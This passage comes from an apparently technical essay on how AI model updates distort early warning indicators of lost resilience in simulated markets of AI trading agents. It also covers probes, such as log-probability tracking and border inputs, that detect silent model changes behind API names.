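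The table applies this to two of the earlier examples: the switch of all traders from Gemini to Sonnet at d = 0.2, and the rise from 0.3 to 0.5 in ρ, the correlation of the agents' errors. Variances are relative to their starting values.

| Share of window after the update | Recovery step: variance | Recovery step: autocorrelation | Noise step: variance | Noise step: autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
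| 0% | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 25% | 1.06 | 0.72 | 1.17 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 1.13 | 0.74 | 1.33 | 0.70 |
| 75% | 1.19 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 1.26 | 0.77 | 1.67 | 0.70 |

Recovery changes in a single step between one round and the next, and most of the resulting change in the price's variance is complete within about five rounds. But the indicators climb steadily for exactly one window length before leveling off. With a window of 100 trading days, an overnight update looks like a 20-week decline in resilience. That length reflects the analyst's choice of window, and a 50-day window would make the same update look like a 10-week decline.

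The recovery step gives almost the same figures as the staged rollout described earlier, in which φ itself rose gradually. Someone who saw only the indicators could not tell whether the agents had changed gradually or all at once.

Unlike the hump, the ramp ends at a correct value. The market does recover more slowly after the switch, and its new φ is 0.77. But the ramp gives the false impression that φ is changing continuously, and an analyst might extrapolate it to a date when φ reaches 1.

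The ramp is also much fainter than the hump. With 500 observations per window, the standard error of the autocorrelation is about 0.03, less than half of the 0.07 rise. With 100 observations, it is about 0.07, as large as the rise, so chance could easily hide or exaggerate the ramp.

A noise step raises only the variance, so it helps to require that both variance and autocorrelation rise, as Le Penru and colleagues recommend. They had in mind one-off events, such as a once-in-a-century drought, which tend to affect variance more than autocorrelation. The rule does not help with a jump in level or a step in recovery, each of which raises both indicators. A measurement step can produce any of these patterns, depending on how it alters the record.

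### Breaks that looked like lasting shocks

Economists faced this problem long before anyone used early warning signals, when they studied whether a shock to the economy, such as a recession, fades or leaves output permanently lower. In the AR(1) model, a shock never fades if φ = 1, which economists call a unit root. φ also approaches 1 at a fold bifurcation, so the standard tests for a unit root check whether the data can rule out a complete loss of recovery.

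*The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis* (Perron, 1989) showed that these tests cannot reject a unit root in a series that always returns to its trend if that trend has a single break, such as a jump. Collecting more data does not solve this, because the result holds even as the record grows without limit.

Perron then derived tests that allow for one break and applied them to 14 macroeconomic series earlier researchers had analysed. With the 1929 crash treated as a sudden change in level, the tests rejected the unit root for 11 of the 14. They also rejected it for quarterly post-war US output when the slope of the trend could change at the 1973 oil price shock. On this reading, most shocks faded and only these two had lasting effects.

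The conclusion depends on treating both events as exogenous, as Perron states. That assumption is debatable for a stock market crash but easier to defend for a model release on a date fixed in advance.

*Unit Root Tests and Mean Shifts* (Edmonds, O'Brien and Podivinsky, 1992) simulated series of 100 observations with s² = 1 and various values of φ, repeating each experiment 9,604 times. At φ = 0.8, a jump of 2 in the mean roughly halved the share of series in which most of the tests correctly rejected a unit root. A jump of 4 reduced that share almost to zero. The mixed-window formula gives similar results. With the jump after observation 40, a true φ of 0.8 would be estimated at about 0.85 for a jump of 2 and 0.92 for a jump of 4.

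In the series without a time trend, jumps after observation 40 or 60 distorted the test results more than jumps after 20 or 80. The formula explains this too, since p(1 − p) is 0.24 for jumps after 40 or 60 and 0.16 for jumps after 20 or 80. The error went in only one direction, since an unnoticed jump did not make the tests reject a real unit root more often than they should.

### Breaks that looked like lasting volatility

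A noise step leaves the autocorrelation of the series unchanged, but it misleads analysts who study volatility itself. Financial economists often use the GARCH(1,1) model, in which the variance of the next disturbance depends on the last squared disturbance and on the last variance:

variance(t) = ω + α × (disturbance(t−1))² + β × variance(t−1)

The sum α + β measures persistence. If it is close to 1, a turbulent spell takes very long to die down. Fitting the model in effect relies on the autocorrelations of the squared disturbances, which under the model are multiplied by α + β with each further lag.

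Suppose the disturbances are independent, but their variance rises from 1 to 4 halfway through the sample. Large squared disturbances then cluster in the second half, so the squares have a small autocorrelation, about 0.12 at every lag if the disturbances are normally distributed. The model can reproduce an autocorrelation that doesn't shrink as the lag grows only if α + β is close to 1, so a single step looks like volatility that never settles.

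*Persistence in variance, structural change, and the GARCH model* (Lamoureux and Lastrapes, 1990) confirmed this with daily stock returns and simulated data. Estimates of persistence were too high when the model did not account for structural shifts. Mikosch and Stărică also found that shifts in the overall variance of returns could make absolute returns look correlated over very long periods. The largest shift in their data fell between 1973 and 1975, around the time of the oil shock that Perron had treated as a break.

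Krämer and Tameze Azamo collected published estimates consistent with this. In daily data, persistence was almost indistinguishable from 1 in samples of 2,000 observations or more. The number of observations does not seem to be the reason, since hourly data with about 3,000 observations gave only 0.4 to 0.7, while monthly data with around 500 gave more than 0.9. Five hundred months are more than 40 years, and a longer period gives the variance more opportunities to shift. For a system of agents, the corresponding quantity would be the number of version changes in the record.

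### Several updates in one window

With more than one update in the window, the term p(1 − p)D² becomes the variance of the versions' mean levels, each weighted by its share of the window. Casini and colleagues write it as a sum over pairs of segments, where a segment is the stretch of data between two version changes. For shares r₁, r₂ and so on, and levels μ₁, μ₂ and so on, each pair adds

rᵢrⱼ(μᵢ − μⱼ)²

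No pair of versions can make a negative contribution, so a second update that reverses the first does not cancel its effect. If three versions each fill a third of the window and the price settles at 100, then 102, then 100 dollars again, the measured variance is 1.89 and the measured autocorrelation is 0.63, while the true values are 1 and 0.3. If the third version instead raises the price to 104 dollars, the measured values are 3.67 and 0.81.

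Liu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Autocorrelation Test under Frequent Mean Shifts*, examined an extreme case, motivated by DNA and RNA sequencing data whose mean shifts constantly. They simulated series of 10,000 independent observations with variance 1, around a mean that jumped 100 times between levels drawn at random from −5 to 5. Because the observations were independent, a test at the 5 percent level should have detected autocorrelation in about 5 percent of the series, but the Box–Pierce test, a standard choice, detected it in all of them.

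One remedy is to subtract each segment's own mean, which works much better for a few well-dated updates than for a hundred. When Liu and colleagues gave the test the exact dates of all the jumps, it still raised false alarms in 16 to 42 percent of cases, depending on the number of lags and the type of noise. Subtracting a mean estimated from the same data pushes the autocorrelation slightly below zero, by about one divided by the segment's length. With segments of about 100 observations, the bias is −0.01, which is as large as the standard error for 10,000 observations. A bias of that size raises the false-alarm rate from 5 to about 17 percent, close to the rate Liu and colleagues measured for a test of the first lag alone. With four segments in 1,000 independent observations, the bias would be only about an eighth of the standard error.

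Their own test avoids estimating the means. It uses the sums T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, where Tₖ is the sum of squared differences between observations k steps apart. A jump falls between one pair of observations one step apart, two pairs two steps apart, and three pairs three steps apart. Its contribution to Tₖ therefore grows in proportion to k and cancels out in T₁ − 2T₂ + T₃. The better of the two versions they tried gave false alarms in 3 to 6 percent of cases.

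This test can show whether a series has any autocorrelation, but it cannot replace φ as an indicator. In an AR(1) process with a given variance, what remains of that combination is proportional to φ(1 − φ)². It is largest at φ = 1/3 and shrinks towards zero as φ approaches 1, which is where an analyst most needs a signal.

Steps in recovery combine differently. If two updates 200 rounds apart each raise φ a little, the indicators in a 500-round window rise for 700 rounds, from the first update until the window contains only rounds after the second. If a provider updates its model every quarter and the window covers a year, each rise begins before the previous one ends, so the indicators don't level off in between.

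The pace of releases can also create a trend. Suppose each new version settles at its own level, drawn independently with a variance of 1, with v = 1 and φ = 0.3 throughout. With one update per window length, the variance in the window averages 1.33 and the autocorrelation is about 0.48. With five updates per window length, they are 1.81 and 0.61. If a provider gradually moved from one update per window length to five, both indicators would rise until the pace levelled off, even though the market's recovery never changed.

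## How an update hides a real loss of resilience

A version change can also cancel the signs of a real loss of resilience, or keep them too faint to detect.

### Quieter agents

If φ rises from 0.70 to 0.85 while s² stays the same, the variance rises by 84 percent, from 1.96 to 3.60. If an update also makes the agents' orders less erratic and cuts s² by 46 percent, the variance ends at 0.544 × 3.60 = 1.96, where it began. The price then swings no more widely than before, although disturbances last more than twice as long.

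Ross and colleagues suggest that better reasoning may shrink the remainders in the agents' orders. In a large market, cutting s² by 46 percent would require the standard deviation of the remainders to fall by 26 percent, if the correlation between them stayed the same. If the more capable version also raised that correlation from 0.3 to 0.5, the variance of each agent's remainders would have to fall by 67 percent rather than 46 percent. A market may therefore become quieter after an update, but it isn't safe to assume that it will.

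The variance can fall even while resilience declines, because the drift raises it gradually and the update cuts it suddenly. Suppose φ drifts steadily from 0.70 to 0.85 over 1,000 rounds, with the update halfway through. The variance rises by 28 percent before the update, drops by 46 percent at the update, and then climbs back to its starting value. Measured in rolling windows of 500 rounds, it falls from 2.21 to 1.62. Without sampling noise, it falls every time the window moves, so Kendall's τ is −1.

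Autocorrelation in the same windows rises from 0.74 to 0.81, so an analyst who relied on it alone would get the warning. But the rule that both indicators must rise, which Boettner and Boers also consider necessary for reliable detection, would suppress this correct warning.

*Robustness of variance and autocorrelation as indicators of critical slowing down* (2012) gives a reason to put more weight on autocorrelation than on variance. In its ecological models, autocorrelation always rose before a transition, but variance sometimes fell because the ecosystem became less sensitive to environmental fluctuations as it neared the threshold. Something similar happens in the simulated market when it becomes deeper.

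### A new version that makes up for the loss

Suppose all traders run Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a gap sensitivity g of 1.15, and the market slowly deepens until the price impact d has fallen from 0.20 to 0.15. Each order now moves the price less, so the agents' corrections are weaker and φ = 1 − d·g rises from 0.77 to 0.83. During the same period, a new model version raises g to 1.53, about the level measured for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite.

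| Market and version | d | g | φ | Variance (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original market, old version | 0.20 | 1.15 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Deeper market, old version | 0.15 | 1.15 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Deeper market, new version | 0.15 | 1.53 | 0.77 | 0.56 |

The autocorrelation ends where it started. The variance falls by 44 percent, because random orders also move the price less in a deeper market. Neither indicator shows a problem, but if the old version were restored, φ would be 0.83 and disturbances would take 3.7 rounds to shrink by half instead of 2.7.

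The repair is real for as long as the new version runs. Resilience is a property of the whole system, including its agents, and this market closes 23 percent of a gap per round, as it did before. The autocorrelation of 0.77 is therefore correct. But the analyst can't see that the market now depends on one version for its recovery, or that the underlying trend may continue. If d kept falling to 0.10, φ would reach 0.85 even with the new version.

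The new version compensates for weak corrections in a deep market, but it also brings runaway overshooting closer if the market suddenly becomes thin. The price stops settling once d·g exceeds 2, which happens at d = 1.74 with the old version and at d = 1.31 with the new one.

Stronger corrections help only if the agents know roughly what the asset is worth. In Ross and colleagues' test with misleading commentary, the share of orders that moved the price towards the true value fell from 100 percent to 68 percent for Gemini, 54 percent for Claude Haiku and 42 percent for Sonnet. In the simple model, agents who share a wrong estimate pull the price to the wrong level, and they do so faster when g is higher. After five rounds, the price would have moved 73 percent of the way to that level with the new version and 61 percent with the old one.

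An update can hide a loss of resilience in this way only if it changes the agents in a way that lowers autocorrelation. In Zhang and colleagues' simulated community, removing tradition lowered autocorrelation by more than three times as much as removing benevolence raised it. The experiment did not test whether the two effects add up, but if they do, the decrease would more than offset the increase.

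### Outliers around the switch

An update can also leave a few wildly wrong values in the record. For example, the new version might format its reports differently, so that a logging program misreads some of them until someone fixes the program.

In *Data gaps and outliers distort critical-slowing-down-based resilience indicators*, Liu, Morr and colleagues (2026) measured how much such values matter. They simulated 10,000 AR(1) series of 1,000 observations each, deleted 5 percent of the values at random, and replaced another 5 percent with outliers. They estimated the recovery rate λ of each series once from the autocorrelation, as ln φ, and once from the variance, as ½ ln(1 − s²/Var(x)), which is the usual variance formula solved for ln φ.

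The outliers lowered the estimate based on autocorrelation, because a stray value resembles neither of its neighbours. This made the simulated systems appear to recover faster than they did, so an analyst relying on autocorrelation could get a late warning. The estimate based on variance changed little. Across the series, the correlation between the two estimates fell from 0.49 without outliers to 0.15 with outliers three to four standard deviations from the mean, and to 0.05 with outliers six to seven standard deviations away.

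These series recovered very quickly, with φ = 0.14, and at such a low φ sampling error alone makes the two estimates disagree. Agreement may hold up better in a slower system, but the bias in the autocorrelation does not go away. If a share c of the observations are isolated outliers, and their average square is m times the ordinary variance, the recorded autocorrelation is about

φ(1 − 2c) / (1 − c + cm)

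Ten misread prices in a window of 500, each five standard deviations from the mean, give c = 0.02 and m = 25. A true φ of 0.85 would then appear as 0.55. If φ had been 0.70 before the update, the analyst would record a clear gain in resilience even though the system had become much less resilient.

A real shock to the price, such as one enormous mistaken order, does not hide slow recovery, because it fades at the market's own rate. Ten misread prices in a row, all five standard deviations too high, act as a brief jump in level and would raise the recorded autocorrelation slightly, from 0.85 to 0.87.

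Deleting the bad values leaves gaps, which cause a milder problem. Each missing value removes one observation from the variance but two pairs of neighbours from the autocorrelation. With gaps and no outliers, Liu, Morr and colleagues found that the correlation between the two estimates fell from 0.81 when 1 percent of the data was missing to 0.34 at 10 percent and 0.21 at 20 percent. The gaps made the estimates noisier but did not make their averages diverge. Deletion is therefore the better choice for a handful of values known to be wrong.

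### Watching a quantity that the loss barely affects

A system of agents has many variables, and usually only one combination of them, called the critical mode, loses stability at a tipping point. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) notes that autocorrelation can warn of a tipping point only if the recorded quantity depends strongly on the critical mode.

*Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2026) works out what happens when the dependence is weak, using a record that mixes a part approaching a fold with an independent part that stays stable. The variances of the two parts add, and the record's autocorrelation is the average of their autocorrelations, weighted by variance.

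Suppose an analyst tracks the average price deviation across ten independent markets with equal variance. One market, with φ = 0.70, is approaching a fold, while the other nine stay at φ = 0.30. At the start, the nine stable markets account for nine-tenths of the average's variance.

| Distance left to the fold | Variance, one market | Variance, average of ten | Autocorrelation, one market | Autocorrelation, average of ten |
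|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| 25% | 2.00 | 1.10 | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| 4% | 5.00 | 1.40 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| 1% | 10.00 | 1.90 | 0.97 | 0.65 |

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen illustrate detection with a threshold 50 percent above the starting variance. The variance of the endangered market crosses this threshold with 44 percent of the distance to the tipping point left, but the variance of the average crosses it with only 3 percent left. By then, an ordinary shock could already have pushed the market past the tipping point.

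An analyst who ignores the stable part will also overestimate the remaining distance to the tipping point. When only a quarter of the distance is left, the variance of the average has grown by 10 percent, which under the fold formula would imply that 83 percent is left. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen show that the error is always an overestimate, and they conclude that a missing signal is not evidence of safety.

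A version change can turn a good measure of resilience into a bad one. For example, the prices of two related assets might both have φ = 0.70 before a new version starts trading mainly on the difference between them. The difference might then recover faster, with φ = 0.55, while the average of the two prices, which now attracts fewer corrective orders, recovers more slowly, with φ = 0.85. An analyst who had always tracked the difference would see resilience improve.

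### Which baseline to keep

Discarding the old data after an update avoids mixing two processes in one window, but it also discards the evidence of slow change. Suppose φ drifts from 0.70 to 0.85 over 5,000 rounds and the provider updates the model every 500. Within each segment, φ rises by only 0.015, about half the standard error of a 500-round estimate. The first and last segments differ by 0.135, more than three standard errors, but an analyst who resets the baseline after each update never compares them.

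Regulators of medical software face a version of this problem. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated a developer who keeps proposing updates to a diagnostic model. One simple policy approved any update that tests showed to be acceptable compared with the current version, which allowed a small loss on some measures of accuracy as long as another improved. Under policies like this one, accuracy regularly deteriorated over a series of approvals, a process known as bio-creep. Policies that limited errors across the whole series reduced the deterioration without blocking many good updates. The study concerned predictive accuracy, but small losses of resilience could accumulate in the same way if each version were compared only with its predecessor.

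An old baseline can recover a warning signal that is absent from the raw data. In *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks*, Bandara, Yu and Masuda (2026) studied the variance across many connected parts of a system at a single moment. In some of their simulations, weakening the connections brought the system closer to collapse but also made its parts more alike, so this variance fell. They recovered the signal by subtracting from each part's value its own average from a time when the system was far from the tipping point, then computing the variance of what remained.

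When connections weakened, in each of four models, the raw variance showed a significant acceleration before the collapse in at most 20 percent of the 40 networks. After a baseline was subtracted, the share was at least 85 percent in eight of the ten scenarios tested and 60 percent in the worst. These models contained no updates. In a system of agents, taking a new baseline after each update would subtract the loss of resilience that had already occurred, along with the harmless differences between the parts.

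Keeping an old baseline can cause false alarms, as Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) found in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*. In their simulation, five GPT-4o-mini agents exchanged answers to questions, and some of the correct answers changed over time. They summarized the state of the system as one number per round and raised an alarm whenever it left a band around a baseline average. With a baseline fixed on rounds 100 to 300, the agents' ordinary learning set off repeated false alarms. With a baseline that always covered the latest 200 rounds, the band moved with the system and the number stayed mostly inside it. However, a moving baseline can miss a change that is slow compared with its window.

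An analyst can use both a recent baseline to catch sudden faults and one from the earliest comparable version to catch losses that build up over many updates. The older baseline will produce more alarms, most of which may have harmless causes, so someone has to decide which ones to dismiss.

### When the update becomes the explanation

An analyst who knows that updates cause false warnings may dismiss a true warning because it followed an update. Some discounting is justified. Suppose the chance of an approaching tipping point is 10 percent, and the indicators rise in 90 percent of such cases but in only 5 percent of others. A rise then increases the probability to 67 percent. If there has just been an update, and harmless updates of that kind produce a rise 60 percent of the time, the same rise increases the probability only to 14 percent. These figures are invented, but the logic does not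 depend on them. The rise is much weaker evidence after an update, but it still makes the danger more likely than it was before, so dismissing the warning entirely discounts it too much.

Frequent updates make this mistake easier. With quarterly updates and a one-year window, there is always an update that the analyst could blame.

More sophisticated statistics can introduce the same bias. Boettner and Boers considered disturbances that are themselves correlated from one step to the next, with lag-1 autocorrelation a. The usual estimate of φ then approaches

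(φ + a) / (1 + aφ)

A measured value of 0.85 could mean that φ is 0.85 and the disturbances are independent, or that φ is still 0.70 and a new version makes longer-lasting errors, with a = 0.37. After the analyst fits an AR(1) model, the residuals have an autocorrelation of about 0.22 in the second case and none in the first.

Boettner and Boers built an estimator that uses these residuals to separate φ from a. It avoided the false alarms that the usual indicators gave when only a increased. But when the disturbances were independent, it detected slightly fewer approaching transitions than those indicators did, because it sometimes counted part of the slowing as a change in the noise.

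Attributing a rise in φ to an update is more convincing when the analyst can say how large the update's effect should be. For example, the switch from Gemini to Sonnet at d = 0.2 accounts for a rise from 0.70 to 0.77. If φ has reached 0.85, the remaining 0.08 needs another explanation.

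## Finding out whether and when the model changed

To attribute part of a rise in φ to an update, an analyst needs to date the update using something other than the indicators. Otherwise the analyst may attribute the rise to whichever update came closest to it. Providers announce the dates of some updates. To date the rest, the analyst can use a probe, a fixed input sent to the model at regular intervals, and watch for a change in the answers.

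### Fixed names, moving names and retirements

Agents request a model by name, and a pinned name always refers to the same version. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic guarantees this for every Claude model ID. IDs since the Claude 4.6 generation, such as claude-sonnet-4-6, are also pinned, although they may look like pointers to the newest release because they contain no date. Agents that use pinned names change model only when their deployer edits the name, and the deployer's configuration history shows exactly when that happened.

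An alias is a model name that the provider can point at a new version. Google's auto-updated aliases always point to the latest stable Gemini model. The alias described in OpenAI's *Chat Latest* points to the model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists the alias's release on May 28, 2026 and updates on June 24, August 6 and October 7. Each update could change every agent that used the alias, even if the deployers did nothing.

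A new version's release date can differ from the date an alias moves to it. According to Anthropic's *Models overview* from 2025, aliases typically moved within a week of a release. Many providers don't publish the date of the move. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) surveyed nine providers in *Silent Updates* and found that only two had a central list of the version behind each alias. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Eight of the nine providers kept a public changelog, but these changelogs recorded launches and prices more reliably than changes in the behaviour of existing models.

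Retirements eventually force even pinned agents to change models. GPT-5 Mini, which kept prices steady in Saxena and colleagues' simulated market, shuts down on December 11, 2026. OpenAI announced this six months ahead, and deployers could switch on any day in between, so a market full of such agents would change gradually up to a known final date. Notice is sometimes shorter. OpenAI gave three months for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and Anthropic gave two for Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. Analysts usually cannot query a model after it shuts down, so they have to measure its behaviour, including its gap sensitivity, before then.

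### Changes behind an unchanged name

A pinned name fixes the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, but not the request router, safety classifiers or sampling logic. Anthropic notes that these can still change, and that the changes occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour.

The differences are not always minor. Three infrastructure bugs intermittently degraded Claude's responses between August and early September 2025, according to a postmortem Anthropic published that September (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bugs affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks. Anthropic could not have recorded the date in a changelog at the time because it didn't know about the fault.

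Suppose a similar fault hit the Gemini traders in the simulated market, and 16 percent of their orders no longer depended on the gap between price and value. The average g would fall from 1.51 to 1.27. At d = 0.2, φ would rise from 0.70 to 0.75, and the variance would rise by 16 percent if s² stayed the same. Both would fall back after the repair. If the indicators were calculated over a rolling window longer than the fault, their rise would be smaller and last longer.

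Providers also announce some changes to existing models. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, three days after releasing the models. On November 3, Anthropic listed a watermark on text from three existing models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. An analyst who reads only launch announcements would miss both changes.

OpenAI's system fingerprint, a code that came with each response and identified the configuration of the servers behind it, changed far too often to date a model update. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 of these codes over two months by sending the same request to six OpenAI model names. They found between 37 and 223 different codes per name. Even for the steadiest name, a dated snapshot of GPT-4o, the most common code appeared in only 19 percent of responses.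 Most of the changes may have had no effect on the answers. OpenAI has since deprecated the field.

Kirgis and colleagues provide better evidence that behaviour can drift under one name. They tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through a name that OpenAI could point at updated versions, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Kaplan (2026) summarizes their work in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. In a more famous example, the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52 to 10 percent between March and June 2023. This is weaker evidence because the comparison used explicitly different versions, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, although *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes the fall as drift without a version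 change.

### Comparing log probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Before choosing a token, it gives every candidate a probability. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest of these, and they reveal much more than the chosen token does. Chauvin and colleagues built a probe on them:

1. Send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities of the top candidates, usually between 5 and 20 of them.
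2. Repeat this several times, because the values fluctuate slightly even when the model stays the same. One reason is that a server processes many users' requests together, and the other requests affect the arithmetic.
3. Repeat the whole procedure later, and average each token's log probability within each of the two batches.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all tokens. Call the result S.
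5. Pool the two batches, shuffle them into two random groups of the same size, and recompute S. Do this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which S is at least as large as the real one.

For example, suppose three tokens have average log-probabilities of −0.50, −1.20 and −2.80 in the earlier batch and −0.62, −1.05 and −2.77 in the later one. The absolute differences are 0.12, 0.15 and 0.03, so their mean, S, is 0.10. If only 4 of 1,000 shuffles give an S at least that large, p = 0.004, and the model or the machines running it have probably changed.

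Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on five models whose weights anyone can download and on 290 altered copies. An altered copy scored higher than an unaltered one 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 87.8 percent for a test of 100 algebra questions. Hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1's prices would cost 14 cents a year with the letter "x" and 332 dollars with the algebra questions.

They then monitored 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) every hour for more than four months. At the usual 5 percent significance level, hourly tests would produce about 438 false alarms per endpoint per year, so they counted a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes.

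| Provider | Changes per endpoint per year | Changes | Endpoint-years observed | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 2.2 | 9 | 4.1 | 14 |
| Lambda | 1.9 | 6 | 3.2 | 18 |
| Azure | 1.3 | 2 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Crusoe | 1.0 | 1 | 1.1 | 4 |
| Nebius | 0.9 | 7 | 8.2 | 36 |
| Chutes | 0.8 | 11 | 13.0 | 71 |
| xAI | 0.4 | 1 | 2.8 | 14 |
| OpenAI | 0.0 | 0 | 6.9 | 19 |
| Hyperbolic | 0.0 | 0 | 1.8 | 8 |
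| DeepSeek | 0.0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| All | 0.86 | 37 | 42.8 | 189 |

The rates for single providers are rough. No changes were detected at OpenAI in 6.9 endpoint-years, but its true rate could still be as high as about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year. Smaller changes would also have gone undetected because the threshold was strict. No provider confirmed any of the changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly, and xAI and Fireworks did not answer. All but three of the changes affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be the most stable.

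Chauvin and colleagues compared each 24-hour stretch with the one before it. After an abrupt change, S grows as answers given after the change fill the later stretch, and it peaks when the boundary between the two stretches falls at the moment of the change. The peak can therefore date an abrupt change to within an hour or so, though the analyst has to wait a day to see it.

### Watching prompts on which two answers are nearly tied

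Only 23 percent of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. Their later method needs only the model's answers. It uses border inputs, which are prompts for which the model is almost equally likely to output either of two tokens.

The method works because of the sampling temperature T, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. If token A leads token B by Δ in the model's raw scores, and no other token is close, then

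probability of A = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/T))

At T = 0.01, an exact tie gives A a probability of 50 percent. A tiny change in the model that puts A ahead by 0.02 raises this to 88 percent. If A had already led by 1, its probability would have been almost 100 percent both before and after, and the answers would not have shown the change. At T = 0 a model should always pick the leading token, but rounding and small fluctuations on the servers mean that it can pick either token when the two are nearly tied.

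To find border inputs, Chauvin and colleagues sent very short prompts three times each at T = 0 and kept those that produced more than one answer. With up to 2,000 prompts per endpoint, they found at least one border input on about three-quarters of 131 endpoints. To monitor an endpoint, they used up to five of its border inputs, recorded 50 answers to each as a reference, and then collected three new answers to each every day.

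Chauvin and colleagues compared new and old answers by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each answer's share before and after. If a prompt's old answers were split evenly between two options, three new answers from an unchanged model give an average distance of 0.25, because three answers can't split evenly between two options. If the model now always gives one of the two old answers, the distance is 0.5, and if it always gives an entirely new one, the distance is 1. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four days.

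In 23 days, 8 of 53 endpoints changed in this lasting way. Together AI's changelog confirms one of the changes. On January 29, 2026, the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a 14-billion-parameter one. The eight changes correspond to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the earlier study. But the later study covered only cheap endpoints, and the two methods used different thresholds, so the higher rate is not evidence that changes have become more frequent.

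A border input for one model is hardly more likely than any other prompt to be nearly tied on a different model, so the analyst has to search for new ones after each change of model. Both probes can also be unavailable on the newest models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra offers neither log probabilities nor a choice of temperature, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 can reject requests that set a temperature.

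For such models, the analyst can repeat a fixed set of realistic tasks and count how many outcomes change, the measure that *RADE* (2026) proposes for comparing versions. Outcomes can also change without an update. Kaplan cites disagreement rates of 2.8 and 7.0 percent when researchers asked the same version the same questions again, and therefore recommends first comparing two samples from the unchanged model as a baseline. The analyst has to do this before an update, because it may be impossible afterwards.

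### Inside or outside the feedback loop

The price affects trading agents' orders, and their orders move the price. If prices begin to recover more slowly, agents will see larger and longer gaps and place different orders, even if nobody has changed the model. It is therefore hard to tell from the agents' logs alone whether the model or the market has changed.

A probe is outside this loop because its prompt, the letter "x", contains no price. A crash or a loss of market depth should therefore not affect the model's answers. If the answers change, the cause is most likely in the model or the machines that run it. If they stay the same while φ rises, the market becomes the likelier cause. In the earlier example, φ rose from 0.77 to 0.83 because the market deepened while all traders kept the same version of Claude Sonnet. A probe of that version would have shown no change, giving the analyst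 reason to look for a cause in the market.

Changed answers show that something outside the market changed, but that change may have coincided with the rise in φ by chance rather than caused it. At the average rate of 0.86 changes a year, about 1.6 percent of weeks and 7 percent of 30-day periods contain a change, so a change within days of the rise would be hard to dismiss as a coincidence. For agents on OpenAI's chat-latest alias, the same match would be weak evidence of a cause, because about two-thirds of the 30-day periods that began between the alias's release and its October update contained an update.

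Market activity may also affect the probe. Chauvin and colleagues mention that some providers might switch to lighter models during peak traffic. If a crash made thousands of agents send more requests at once, the extra load could change the probe's answers. Anthropic denied in its postmortem that it ever reduces quality because of demand or server load, but an analyst cannot assume this of every provider. Changes in the answers that come and go with trading volume would be a reason to suspect this kind of switching.

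### Changes that a probe exaggerates or misses

A very sensitive probe will detect changes that don't matter. The log-probability method can detect a single step of fine-tuning (further training) on just one example. On one endpoint run by Chutes, the returned tokens changed but their probabilities didn't, which Chauvin and colleagues attribute to a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens. Neither kind of change necessarily affects any trades. A detection gives the analyst a date to investigate, but only a test on trading decisions can show whether the agents now behave differently.

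If that test only counts changed outcomes, it will miss any change within the same type of outcome, as *RADE* notes. When the price is 10 dollars too low, an average Gemini trader buys about 15 units and an average Sonnet trader about 11.5. Both count as "buy", so a switch from Gemini to Sonnet could leave the count at zero while φ rises from 0.70 to 0.77. The analyst therefore also has to measure gap sensitivity for each version.

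Other changes don't affect the probe's answers. A text probe could not have revealed OpenAI's image-encoding bug, although the bug could have affected agents that read price charts. Reasoning, the text some models write before answering, can also hide a change. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice and varied how much of it was harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers barely changed until 90 percent of the advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, they shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. A one-token probe with reasoning off may detect a change that reasoning agents don't show, so the analyst should also test the model with the agents' own settings.

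Faults that affect only some requests are especially easy to miss. If 16 percent of requests go to a faulty server, the average log probability moves by only 16 percent of the difference between the two servers. To push S past the threshold of 1.0, the faulty server's log probabilities would have to differ by an average of 6.25, which corresponds to probabilities about 500 times higher or lower. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test for such cases that looks for individual responses the claimed model would be unlikely to write. With a tenth of requests going to a different model and a sample of 200 responses, the test detected the substitution in 99 percent of trials in the median case, but in one of the 16 combinations tested it always failed. It requires the claimed model's weights, so it works only for open-weight models.

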